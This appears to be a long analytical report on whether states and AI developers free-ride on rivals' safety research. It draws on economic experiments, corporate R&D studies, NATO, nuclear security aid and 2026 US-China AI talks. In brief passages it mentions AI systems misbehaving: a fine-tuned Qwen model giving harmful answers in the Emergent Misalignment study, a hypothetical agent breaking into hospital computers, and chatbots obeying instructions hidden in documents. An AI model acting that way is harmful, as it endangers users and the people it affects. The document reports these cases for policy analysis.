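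Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The opponent's last move mattered more. Players again cooperated conditionally, but here this spread unsafe play. A player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

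The title refers to the finding that players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher with each step behind. The evidence for this is thin because Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analysis in advance, and the effect is statistically significant in only one of their two full models (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). A simpler model shows a weak effect in the opposite direction. They also caution that these associations do not show that one round's events caused the next round's choices.

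The game has no safety spillover. One player's caution does not reduce the other's risk, and a setback hurts only the player who suffers it, so θ and ω are both zero. The unsafe choices are therefore evidence about racing rather than free-riding.

### A race with spillovers

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, included spillovers in a race but no safety choice. Pairs of players raced to a patent, each choosing no, low or high research effort in every round. If both did some research, each gained an extra point of knowledge from the other. A player who did none gained nothing, so pure free-riding was impossible.

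Players tried hardest when they were level and least when they were behind. The contrast with the AI race may come from the payoffs, since catching up cost money in the patent race, while choosing Unsafe in the AI race paid a bonus. Players also invested more after a round in which they had received a spillover. Borrowed knowledge can encourage research, which would fit this result, but a spillover also showed that the rival was still competing, and that could have raised investment too.

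It is unclear how far these results apply to governments. Andreoni's players earned $13.36 on average, and the AI race experiment paid a bonus of at most £5. One person making choices on a screen is also a poor model of a defence ministry, where several offices may compete for a testing budget. In the AI race, players could see their opponent's last choice and accumulated risk, which a military would struggle to learn about its rival. Most importantly, the players in these games are usually not enemies. The loser of the AI race misses out on the prize, but the winner cannot then use the technology against the loser.

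No published experiment appears to vary the spillover rate, θ, in a race where players can trade safety for speed. In a fairly simple game that did so, two players would divide a budget between speed and safety research, and the winner's chance of avoiding a disaster would depend on its own safety research plus θ times the loser's. Experimenters would set θ at 0, 0.5 or 1 for different pairs and record research and risk separately. In the earlier example of a race between bitter rivals, spillovers reduced both research and the chance of a disaster. If real players cut their research by more than half when θ rose from 0 to 1, spillovers would make the race more dangerous instead.

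Experimenters could separate free-riding from racing by asking each player how much research she would do for each amount her opponent might do. A free-rider would do less as the opponent did more. The race example predicts that players would instead do more, or the same amount if θ = 1. Experimenters could add enmity by fining the loser whenever the winner avoided a disaster. They could also let players decide whether to share each finding, since governments have some control over θ.

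## Field evidence from company research, defence research and nuclear security

No published data set appears to cover both a state's spending on military AI safety and its rival's. The closest evidence on how organisations with real budgets respond to each other's research comes from companies, military research in general and nuclear security.

### Telling a rival's knowledge from its competition

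A firm gains from a competitor's research when it learns something from it, and loses when the research helps the competitor take its customers. An economist who sees only the combined effect can't tell a small spillover from a large one offset by lost customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects by measuring how close American companies were in technology and, separately, in product markets. For example, a company that makes cameras for surgeons and one that makes them for drones may patent in the same fields without sharing any customers.

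Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, applied the same method to more firms and extended most of the data to 2015. They sorted each firm's patents into 426 technology classes and gave each pair of firms a similarity score from 0 to 1. If one firm has half its patents in optics and half in software, and another has half in software and half in batteries, their score is 0.5. They then multiplied every other firm's accumulated research spending by its score and added up the results. A firm with $100 million of past research and a score of 0.5 adds $50 million to the pool another firm might learn from. They built a second pool the same way, but based the similarity scores on the industries firms sell in.

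The two pools correspond roughly to θ and ω. Closeness in technology indicates whether a firm could use another's findings, and closeness in product markets indicates whether it loses when the other succeeds. Two militaries that build armed drones, for example, are close in both.

Firms in the same field may all do more research at once because demand for their products has risen, which would look like a spillover. Both teams checked for this using tax credits. When an American state's tax credit makes research cheaper, companies with laboratories there do more of it for a reason unrelated to demand, and the economists can see what happens to other firms.

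Bloom and colleagues found that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. An update of the study put the return at 58 per cent for society and 14 per cent for the firm. This is good evidence that companies do too little research from society's point of view, but it doesn't show that spillovers led any of them to do less than they would have done in isolation.

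The next table shows the change associated with a 10 per cent rise in each pool, calculated from the update's main estimates without the tax-credit correction.

| Outcome for the firm | Firms close in technology do 10% more | Firms close in product markets do 10% more |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, relative to fixed capital | +3.1% | −0.8% |
| Patents, weighted by citations | +2.7% | −0.8% |
| Productivity | +2.3% | No clear effect |
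| Own research, relative to sales | +1.2% | +0.5% |

The last row bears most directly on free-riding. (The paper's text gives 12.5 and 5.4 per cent, but its coefficients imply about a tenth of that.) If firms cut their own research when others did more, the first figure in that row would be negative. Instead, firms did slightly more research, and the tax-credit estimate is higher still, at 1.9 per cent. In the original sample of 705 firms, the response to technological neighbours was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, while the response to direct competitors was positive. On average, company research efforts look like mild complements. One possible reason is that firms need absorptive capacity.

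The figure for direct competitors may overstate how much a firm increases its research, because it measures research relative to sales. If a competitor's new product cuts the firm's sales by 0.5 per cent and the firm leaves its research budget alone, the ratio still rises by 0.5 per cent. The figure for technological neighbours probably understates the increase in the research budget, because the neighbours' research tends to raise the firm's sales.

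These estimates also describe how firms respond to the amount of research that others do. They don't show what would happen if θ itself rose, because no one changed how much knowledge leaked. They don't give a usable value for θ either. A rough conversion compares how much a dollar in the technology pool adds to a firm's productivity with how much a dollar of the firm's own research adds. The dollar in the pool adds about 17 per cent as much at the sample's average values and about 1 per cent as much at the median values, which is too wide a range to help choose between the rows of the earlier models.

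Another firm may be close in both respects, as a rival military would be. At the average size of the two pools, the simple estimates suggest that an extra dollar of such a firm's research raises the first firm's market value, because the benefit of learning exceeds the loss of business. With the tax-credit estimates, the loss is larger. The evidence that knowledge spills over between companies is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a firm gains from its closest competitor's research.

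Spillovers also change over time. Lucking and colleagues found that the benefit to a company's market value from its technological neighbours' research was 48 per cent larger in the decade around the dot-com boom than in the late 1980s, and then fell back. A state's estimate of θ for AI in one period could easily be wrong for the next.

### When rivals use a firm's science

A firm also has to decide how much research to do when it knows others will use the results. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, looked for evidence on this decision in the scientific papers that companies publish. Inventors often cite such papers in their patents. A citation in the company's own patents suggests that it used the research itself, while one in a competitor's patents suggests that the research spilled over. Earlier studies had mostly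 inferred spillovers from how similar firms were, so citations are more direct evidence, though inventors may cite a paper they barely used or omit one they did use.

A draft of the paper, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), describes the data, which cover about 800,000 publications and 3,807 American manufacturers from 1980 to 2015. It also gives a simple model in which research lowers a firm's product development costs but may also lower a competitor's. Suppose a project costs $10 million and saves the firm $14 million in development. The firm gains $4 million if nothing leaks, but loses $2 million if the competitor uses the results to improve its own products and takes $6 million of the firm's profit.

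The competitor in this model does no research, so the firm has none to borrow and its cutback can't be free-riding. The firm cuts back to protect its lead, as in the duopoly models. The prediction is clear only if the two firms' development decisions do not affect each other. If a better product from one firm changes how much the other develops, research could rise or fall.

As expected, companies published more science when their own patents were more likely to use it and less when competitors' patents were. Investors also seemed to value a firm's science less when competitors used it. In a familiar example, discoveries from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto often ended up at Apple, Microsoft and 3Com, although for a time Xerox made enough from the laser printer to recoup its investment.

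Arora and colleagues do not claim that these relationships are causal, although they also used tax credits to check them. Applying the results to states raises another difficulty, because the study counts publications rather than research. A firm whose competitors use its papers can stop publishing and continue the research, and a defence ministry can do the same by classifying its results. In the model, the ministry would have lowered θ without changing x, but an outsider counting papers would wrongly conclude that it had cut its research.

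Over the period, competitors' use of corporate science grew faster than companies' own use. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may have helped shift company budgets from research to development, which patents and secrecy protect better. Militaries could make a similar shift. A defence ministry worried about leaks might spend less on general methods for testing drone vision and more on trials of its own drones, whose results would help a rival less. Its total safety budget could stay the same while less of it went to research that others could use.

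Competitors' better products take sales from a company, so even a solid causal estimate would apply only to safety findings for which ω is negative.

### Military research that draws in other research

In a study of defence research, *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) asked whether companies cut their own research when the government pays for more. The public-goods models suggest they might, because outside money can replace voluntary contributions.

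They found the opposite. A 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 per cent rise in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. In an industry where the government spends $100 million on research and companies spend $200 million, another $10 million of public money would bring in $10 million to $12 million of private money.

A government may favour industries that were about to expand anyway, which would produce the same pattern. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), the published version, addresses this by using predicted changes in defence research to isolate increases that did not come from an industry's own prospects. Military budgets depend heavily on threats and politics, so they are less likely than other subsidies to follow commercial success. The data cover industries in OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) and individual firms in France.

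When one country's government funded more research in an industry, companies in the same industry abroad also did more of their own. This finding is the most relevant to rival states, and it counts against the idea that foreigners simply wait for the results. Moretti and colleagues also found that the private research that defence spending prompted raised productivity, so the extra money bought more than higher salaries for scientists.

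But it is hard to say why the foreign companies responded. They may have learned something that made their own research more productive, which would be a knowledge spillover, or they may have feared falling behind, which would be a race. Either would raise their spending. The response also came from companies, and a foreign defence ministry might react differently, especially if the companies' work meant it needed to do less itself.

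Most OECD members are on friendly terms, and China is not a member. Defence research is also mainly about performance, such as faster aircraft and better radar. An American programme to improve drone engines would give a Chinese manufacturer an obvious reason to do more research. A programme to stop drones from firing near ferries would create less commercial pressure, so the foreign response could be much smaller.

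### Why NATO is a poor guide to rivals

The best-known evidence of free-riding between states comes from NATO. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated military protection as partly a public good among allies. If American forces deter an attack on Western Europe, they protect Denmark whether or not Denmark pays. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that an alliance would spend too little in total and that its larger members would pay more than their proportional share. They supported both conclusions with data from NATO and the United Nations.

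NATO's figures for 1964, as given in the University of Georgia's *International Alliances*, a set of course slides, broadly fit the second.

| Country | National product, billion dollars | Defence budget, share of national product |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0% |
| Germany | 89.0 | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0% |
| Netherlands | 15.0 | 4.9% |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3% |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8% |

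Denmark had little reason to match the American share. Doing so would have cost about another $440 million, which was a heavy burden for Denmark but less than 1 per cent of what the United States was already spending, so it would have bought the Danes very little extra protection.

Turkey doesn't fit this pattern, because it was poorer than Denmark but devoted a larger share of its income to defence than Germany did. It also shared a border with the Soviet Union. Later economists allowed for such cases by treating defence as a bundle of products, some of which help the whole alliance and some only the country that pays. Troops on the Turkish border helped protect both Turkey and the alliance. American spending was also high partly because the United States had commitments in Asia, which would have been expensive even if every European ally had paid more.

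The figures are consistent with free-riding but don't isolate it, because they compare large and small countries in a single year. Direct evidence would be a small ally cutting its budget because a larger one had raised its own.

Allies also have a positive stake ω in nearly everything their partners buy. If the United States builds a more reliable missile, Denmark is safer and can spend less on missiles, but China may respond by spending more. Safety research fits neither case neatly, because a rival's stake in it can be positive or negative.

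NATO allies also free-ride on protection they receive without doing anything, whereas a state that reads its rival's paper on testing drones in fog still has to adapt the test and run it. Accident prevention is the part of the military AI problem that most resembles NATO, since one side's care also protects the other. But it is closer to a weakest-link good, which leaves less room for free-riding than there was in NATO.

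### Safety help between nuclear rivals

In nuclear security, a rival helped the Soviet Union, and later Russia, with safety. The recipient was free-riding if it spent less of its own money on safety as a result.

The permissive action links of the early 1960s are a fairly pure case of shared knowledge. The United States passed on the basic idea of these warhead locks, but the Soviet Union still had to design, build and install its own. The idea could replace only the first part of that work, and probably the cheapest. It might even have led Moscow to spend more, if some Soviet warheads would otherwise have gone without such locks for longer. Soviet military budgets were secret, so outsiders can't compare spending before and after.

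Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some countries and withheld it from others. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. Ding argues that a government can share a simple device by explaining its principle, but that sharing a complex one requires tacit knowledge, which engineers pass on by working together. Working together takes trust, which is more likely between scientists who have already cooperated.

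This helps explain why θ can be high for one safety technology and low for another. It also suggests that θ depends on personal contacts as well as on what a government decides to publish. RAND researchers make a related point about AI, drawing on the permissive action links to argue that past contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. With China, they think it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting. These discussions would reveal less about American capabilities. They would also give a Chinese ministry less research to use in place of its own.

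Ding studies how a state decides whether to share safety knowledge with a rival. A state can free-ride only on knowledge that reaches it, and his cases show that rivals do sometimes share. He does not measure whether the receiving state then did less safety work of its own.

More evidence is available from 1991 onward. That year, Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help the collapsing Soviet Union secure and dismantle its nuclear weapons. American agencies later paid for fences, alarms, radiation detectors and accounting systems at Russian sites that held weapons or the material to make them. They also paid for training, and American and Russian weapons scientists worked together, so the Russians gained some knowledge as well as equipment.

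Critics said that American taxpayers were freeing Russian money for new weapons. Rich Kelly made this case in *The Nunn-Lugar Act*, a 1996 briefing for the libertarian Cato Institute. Congress had foreseen the problem, and the 1991 law required the president to certify that a recipient was committed to investing substantial resources of its own in dismantling weapons and to forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs. But the certification covered a government's commitments, not its actual spending, and money saved at a storage site is difficult to trace through a defence budget.

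Whether the critics were right depends on what Russia would have spent without the aid. Suppose a site needs 10 units of security and Russia would have paid for 4. The United States then installs equipment worth 6. If Russia keeps paying for its 4 units, the site is fully protected and the aid frees no money for weapons. If Russia pays for only 1, it can spend the money for the other 3 elsewhere, as the critics feared, but the site still has 7 units of security instead of the 4 it would have had without the aid. The aid could free at most the cost of the 4 units Russia would have paid for without it.

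In the 1990s, that amount was probably small at many sites, because the Russian state was short of money and often struggled to pay its soldiers and nuclear workers on time. This limits how much money the aid could have freed for weapons, at least in the early years. The argument is weaker for the 2000s, when oil revenue gave the Russian government more money that it could have spent on security itself.

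Congress wanted Russia to maintain the American-funded security upgrades at its nuclear sites without American money by the start of 2013. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found real progress in security at the sites but was uncertain whether the upgrades would last. One reason was that some sites had limited means to maintain the equipment once American support ended.

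That finding fits two explanations. A site that cannot afford to repair its alarms probably could not have afforded to buy them, in which case American money replaced little Russian spending. But a ministry that expected the United States to keep paying also had a reason not to budget for repairs. That would be free-riding, and it would have got worse the more reliably the Americans paid. An audit of the equipment can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show what Russia would have done if it had expected no further help.

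At the end of 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had soured relations, Russia turned down most further American help at its nuclear sites and said that it would pay for their security itself. If Russia had been free-riding, its own spending should have risen once the aid stopped, whereas security should have declined if it had been unable or unwilling to pay. Both outcomes are hard to check, because Russia publishes little about what it spends on guarding nuclear material and American specialists lost much of their access to the sites.

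Most of the aid was also equipment, whereas the models are about safety knowledge. A donor that pays for a fence saves the recipient that expense, but explaining how to detect missing plutonium may create a new one, because the recipient needs instruments and trained staff to use the method.

The United States chose to help where it had an obvious stake. Plutonium stolen in Russia could have ended up in a bomb in an American city, and guarding it did not improve Russia's missiles. The case is therefore most relevant to AI safety measures that prevent accidents or theft without improving a weapon. It provides little evidence about how a rival would respond to findings that also made its drones more accurate, since the United States would be least likely to share those findings.

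## What AI developers and states do now

A developer is free-riding if it does less safety research than it would have done without other people's findings, so a low safety budget alone doesn't show free-riding. Suppose one company spends $5 million a year on safety research and would spend the same if its competitors published nothing. It may be careless, but it isn't free-riding. Another company spends $50 million but would have spent $70 million if it had needed to work everything out for itself. It is free-riding, even though it spends ten times as much as the first.

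The best evidence of free-riding would come from a sudden change in what other developers publish. If a leading developer stopped releasing its safety methods and lagging developers then hired more safety researchers, they had probably been relying on the leader's work. But developers have changed how much they publish while also growing fast and facing new laws, so it is hard to isolate the effect of publication. Outsiders can still see which methods developers have adopted from rivals and roughly how much safety research each developer does.

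### Safety methods that rivals have adopted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of safety research spilling over to rivals. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and American and Chinese developers now train chatbots with it or methods derived from it. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, firms have refined the method extensively, and it remains central to the most advanced systems. Research continued even though rivals could use the method freely, but it also makes chatbots more useful, which is enough reason for a company to keep improving it.

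Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, has also spread to a Chinese competitor. In this technique, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, which replaces much of the human feedback. In its technical report on V3 (2024), DeepSeek says it used this approach on questions without a checkable answer, and credits it with better results in subjective evaluations. Anthropic had presented the technique as a way to make models harmless, but it also helped DeepSeek build a better product, so an American official worried about DeepSeek's progress might have preferred that Anthropic keep it secret.

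DeepSeek borrows tests as well. Its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model includes scores on several public safety tests, including HarmBench, which a mostly American team had built. DeepSeek also wrote its own safety test, with questions in Chinese and English. It seems to be adding to what it borrowed more than using it to avoid work, though nobody outside the company knows what it would have done without HarmBench.

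Western researchers also use Chinese safety work. In 2023, researchers at Peking University released BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. A year later, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, used it to test WildGuard, its filter for harmful requests and answers. Western researchers also experiment on Chinese models, because Alibaba and others let anyone download them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write insecure computer code and found that it sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Alibaba can read the results for free, although others did the research.

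Some safety knowledge spreads between countries through joint research. US and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers. It remained so in the study's data, which exclude 2023 onward because the records were incomplete. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author. Co-authors also pass on tacit skill, so the number of joint papers is a poor measure of how much knowledge each one transfers.

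### What does not travel

Much safety work has little value outside the company that did it. An engineer who finds a prompt that makes one model reveal dangerous information can fix that model, but the same prompt may not work on a competitor's model. A map of the internal features of one network does not describe another network. Even a good public test requires computing power to run and skilled people to interpret the results.

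A rough calculation, using invented percentages and budget shares, shows how much this affects the spillover rate, θ. Suppose a rival can use 80 per cent of a developer's general methods, 5 per cent of the developer's work on testing and fixing its own system, and none of what the developer spends on training staff and buying computing power.

| Type of safety work | Share a rival can use | Company's budget | Military's budget |
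|---|---|---|---|
| General methods | 80% | 30 | 10 |
| Testing and fixing its own system | 5% | 50 | 70 |
| Staff training and computing power | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| Spillover rate θ for the whole budget | | 0.27 | 0.12 |

So θ can be low even when published methods reach a rival almost freely. In the logarithmic model with no stake in the rival's safety, each side's research would fall by about 21 per cent at the company's θ and by about 10 per cent at the military's. Real cuts could be larger if the general methods mattered most. Still, a high estimate of θ based on the number of open papers is probably too high, because it reflects the part of the budget that spills over most easily.

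### Counting safety research

Counts of safety research depend heavily on what they include. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counted roughly 30,000 AI safety papers worldwide from 2017 to 2022. About 40 per cent had American authors and 12 per cent, or some 50 papers a month, had Chinese authors. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a report by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month over the six months before its publication in May 2024. The figures differ because Concordia counted only technical papers on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, while the Observatory used a much broader definition.

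Both counts are out of date. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that Chinese researchers have since moved into new subjects, including the security of AI agents and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network). The counts also leave out unpublished work, and they give a paper that took two people a month the same weight as one that took twenty people a year.

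If the Observatory's shares were a fair guide to research effort, China would do about 30 units of research for every 100 in the United States. At θ = 0.5, China would have 80 units of knowledge, 50 of which came from American research, while the United States would have 115, only 15 of which came from Chinese research. Chinese laboratories would then depend far more on American work than American laboratories would on Chinese work. But this would not show that China was free-riding, because it might have fewer safety researchers and do 30 units even in isolation.

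The most recent broad comparison of individual companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which independent reviewers grade developers in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. The grades cover governance and transparency as well as technical research, so they don't show how much research a developer does. A developer that does good work in secret would score badly, while one with a modest research programme and a clear safety policy could score fairly well.

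### Why some developers do little

The three failing companies are from the United States, China and France, so the failures aren't limited to Chinese developers using American research. All three can read the same papers as Meta. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and access to those papers can't explain why two companies with the same access moved in opposite directions.

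Free-riding is also a poor explanation for the failing grades because a company that relied on its competitors' safety research would at least apply what they had published. It would do little research of its own, but its product might be reasonably safe. A company that does little research and also neglects freely available methods seems to have a different problem, such as a lack of interest or a belief that the danger is remote. The index isn't enough to establish that a company neglects these methods, since reviewers may mark it down for practices it follows but hasn't disclosed.

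In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout offers another explanation. He argues that companies have commercial reasons to work on frequent, visible failures, such as chatbots inventing facts, because a more reliable product wins customers, but preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reward. Start-ups that are losing money and have promised investors rapid growth may also fear falling behind more than they fear an accident that might never happen. These motives would hold back research on preventing catastrophes even if competitors published none of their own.

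Trout's evidence includes reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team studying the control of superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted society to give safety research higher priority. When the question included common problems such as biased decisions as examples of safety research, the same share wanted more, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. However, the survey measures opinion and can't show whether neglect is caused by spillovers or by a race.

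The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that developers may put speed ahead of managing risks and have incentives to keep important information private. Such secrecy would make free-riding harder.

A government may also do little because it disagrees about the danger. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a Chinese state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of highly capable AI but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, so it was evidently willing to do its own research on a danger it considered pressing. An American paper on loss of control would not have changed the think tank's priorities unless it also persuaded the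 think tank that loss of control was more likely.

### Making developers pay together

Trout thinks spillovers hold back exploratory research. Small improvements to an established method pay for themselves, but exploratory work is expensive from the start, may fail, and often helps competitors as much as the company that paid for it. Many safety fields are young enough for such work to matter. Trout dates the science of controlling untrustworthy AI systems, for example, to a recent paper by Greenblatt and colleagues.

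Suppose a new way to control untrustworthy agents would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $40 million to each of five companies. No company would fund it alone, even though it would be worth $200 million to them together. If each paid $20 million, all five would benefit, but each would prefer that the other four pay.

Trout proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual, a specialised insurer that the developers own together. He also considers a joint underwriting association, in which several insurers share the risk. The mutual would bear the losses from an accident at any of the companies, so it would gain from research that made all of them safer. Premiums would fund that research, so no developer could use the results without helping to pay for them.

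The American nuclear industry is a partial precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators realised that one careless operator could ruin all their reputations. They founded an institute to inspect plants, conduct research and collect good practice. A mutual insurer later made membership a condition of its policies and used the inspections when setting premiums. Trout considers the scheme unusually effective self-regulation, but says it works partly because federal regulators can still revoke a licence.

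The years before the accident are less encouraging. Operators already had liability insurance, and a 1975 change in the law made all of them share the cost of a very large accident at any plant. This gave every operator a financial stake in its competitors' safety, much like a positive ω. But they would pay only after an accident, and they did not build an effective joint body until one had happened. Four years may have been too short to judge the arrangement, but their experience suggests that a share in a distant loss can be too weak a motive to start research, which is a problem for the idea that fear of an accidental war will lead rivals to cooperate on safety.

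Trout accepts that insurers would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that had no bearing on the systems they insured. He expects them to do more for research on controlling agents, testing for dangerous capabilities and perhaps interpretability. Insurance would therefore help least with the most exploratory research, where he argues that spillovers and upfront costs do the most harm. His evidence for a shortage of safety research is also indirect, since he infers it from the general economics of research and does not measure how much anyone would have spent without spillovers. He works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the paper.

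An insurance mandate needs a government that can enforce it. No one can require the Chinese military and the Pentagon to buy policies from the same insurer, and neither would let the other's representatives inspect its weapons to set a premium. For rival states, the more practical question is which research they could share voluntarily.

### What rivals could share, and at what risk

Bucknall and colleagues describe the dangers of cooperating with a rival on technical safety research. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere or help the rival catch up. It could also reveal sensitive information. For example, a test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon may contain knowledge that a government wants to protect. A partner could also use the cooperation to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides built.

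They conclude that verification mechanisms and protocols may be particularly suitable areas for cooperation. A verification mechanism lets one side check the other's claims about an AI system, ideally without seeing the system's secrets. A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as a common way to carry out and record a safety test. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent during the Cold War, when they worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment.

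These areas also leave less room for free-riding than most safety research. If China wants to prove that it has kept a model within an agreed limit, it has to install the verification system itself, even if it borrows the American design. The Americans gain nothing from a check that only they have installed. The invention is still a best-shot good, so each side might wait for the other to come up with it.

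Methods that make a model follow instructions better seem more tempting to borrow and more dangerous to share, since they would also improve a rival's weapons. This suggests that governments are most willing to share findings that a rival can't easily use in place of its own work. If so, even successful official cooperation will provide little evidence about free-riding.

The paper compares risks and does not estimate benefits, so it can't show which joint project would do the most for safety. It also doesn't examine whether a state would cut its own research after cooperating. The paper notes that the rules universities and companies follow when working with foreign partners, such as checks on sanctions lists, mostly don't account for what is specific to a given technology. Under those rules, universities and companies may scrutinize a partner's identity more than whether a safety method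 also makes weapons better.

Some researchers already plan safety research together. The steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a document on safety research priorities, included professors from Berkeley and Tsinghua University and the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory. They took part as individuals and did not bind any government. Agreeing on priorities could still keep two laboratories from duplicating work, which would make each unit of borrowed research more useful. Each laboratory would also learn what the other was likely to do, which it has to know before it can decide to wait for the other's research.

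### What militaries publish about testing

Besides the open-source tools for testing drone vision, Western defence ministries publish rules about what testers must check. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests against an adaptive opponent who uses countermeasures. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. A Chinese tester could use either as a checklist, but would not learn from it how to simulate such an opponent or how any American or British weapon had performed.

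A foreign military that downloads a testing tool has no reason to announce it, so public evidence probably understates how often this happens. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at institutes under the Chinese military's main research academy, had used a general AI model, one of Meta's openly released Llama models, to build a tool for military intelligence work. The case shows that military researchers will build on a rival country's technology when they can download it. However, they wanted the model's abilities, and the report does not show that they used any of Meta's safety research or dropped a safety project of their own.

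This route may matter more as commercial developers do more military work, which the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute flagged as an emerging risk. When armies adapt commercial models, they can also use safety findings about those models. For example, a paper on why chatbots obey instructions hidden in a document could help both the Pentagon and its rivals protect a system that reads intelligence reports.

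The US military has reduced its testing capacity, but this fits a desire for speed or savings much better than it fits free-riding on a rival's tests. In May 2025, the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office that oversees operational testing of American weapons to cut its staff from 94 to 46. He said this would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year. The office covers all major weapons and doesn't specialise in AI. Nothing in his reasons suggests that he expected to use Chinese tests instead, and it is hard to imagine an American official relying on them for an American weapon.

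China does not publish what it spends on testing military AI, so no one outside its government can check whether that spending fell when the Americans released their tools. Even if spending fell, the Chinese military might have had domestic reasons for the cut, as Hegseth did.

### What the US–China dialogue has agreed

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the two governments described the outcome in similar terms, except that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence". Neither description includes joint safety research.

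Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, went somewhat further on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be the closest the dialogue has come to sharing safety knowledge. But Bessent was only stating an expectation, and best practices are the kind of general knowledge that already passes between the two sides most easily. If officials exchanged only what their developers had published, θ would hardly change.

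After the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the governments left this out of their written statements. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that they have not explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding limits how a military may use AI and doesn't commit either side to any research. It could create demand for research, because a commander with three seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved only in name, and someone would have to find out how much time and information a real decision takes.

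Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the dialogue to produce a way of reporting incidents, not technological cooperation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the two governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to share those reports. Such reports could spread a different kind of safety knowledge. If a Chinese agent broke into a hospital's computers and Beijing explained what had gone wrong, American developers could look for the same flaw without having had such an accident themselves. A developer that could count on these reports might also do less testing of its own, but that seems a small worry while the two sides have not agreed on what counts as an incident.

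The rivalry limits how far the talks can go. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in an American lead makes him more willing to talk. A leader who shares safety findings because he feels safely ahead may stop when the gap narrows, and a Chinese laboratory that had relied on those findings would then have to rebuild its own safety programme.

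*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives 27 November 2026 as the date for the next round of the US-China AI dialogue. The two governments could use it to discuss a modest subject, the research gap that Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council described to VOA. He said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start a war, escalate a conflict or prolong one. Developing them would not require weapons data from either side. A scenario written in Washington would be just as useful in Beijing, so each government could leave the work to the other.
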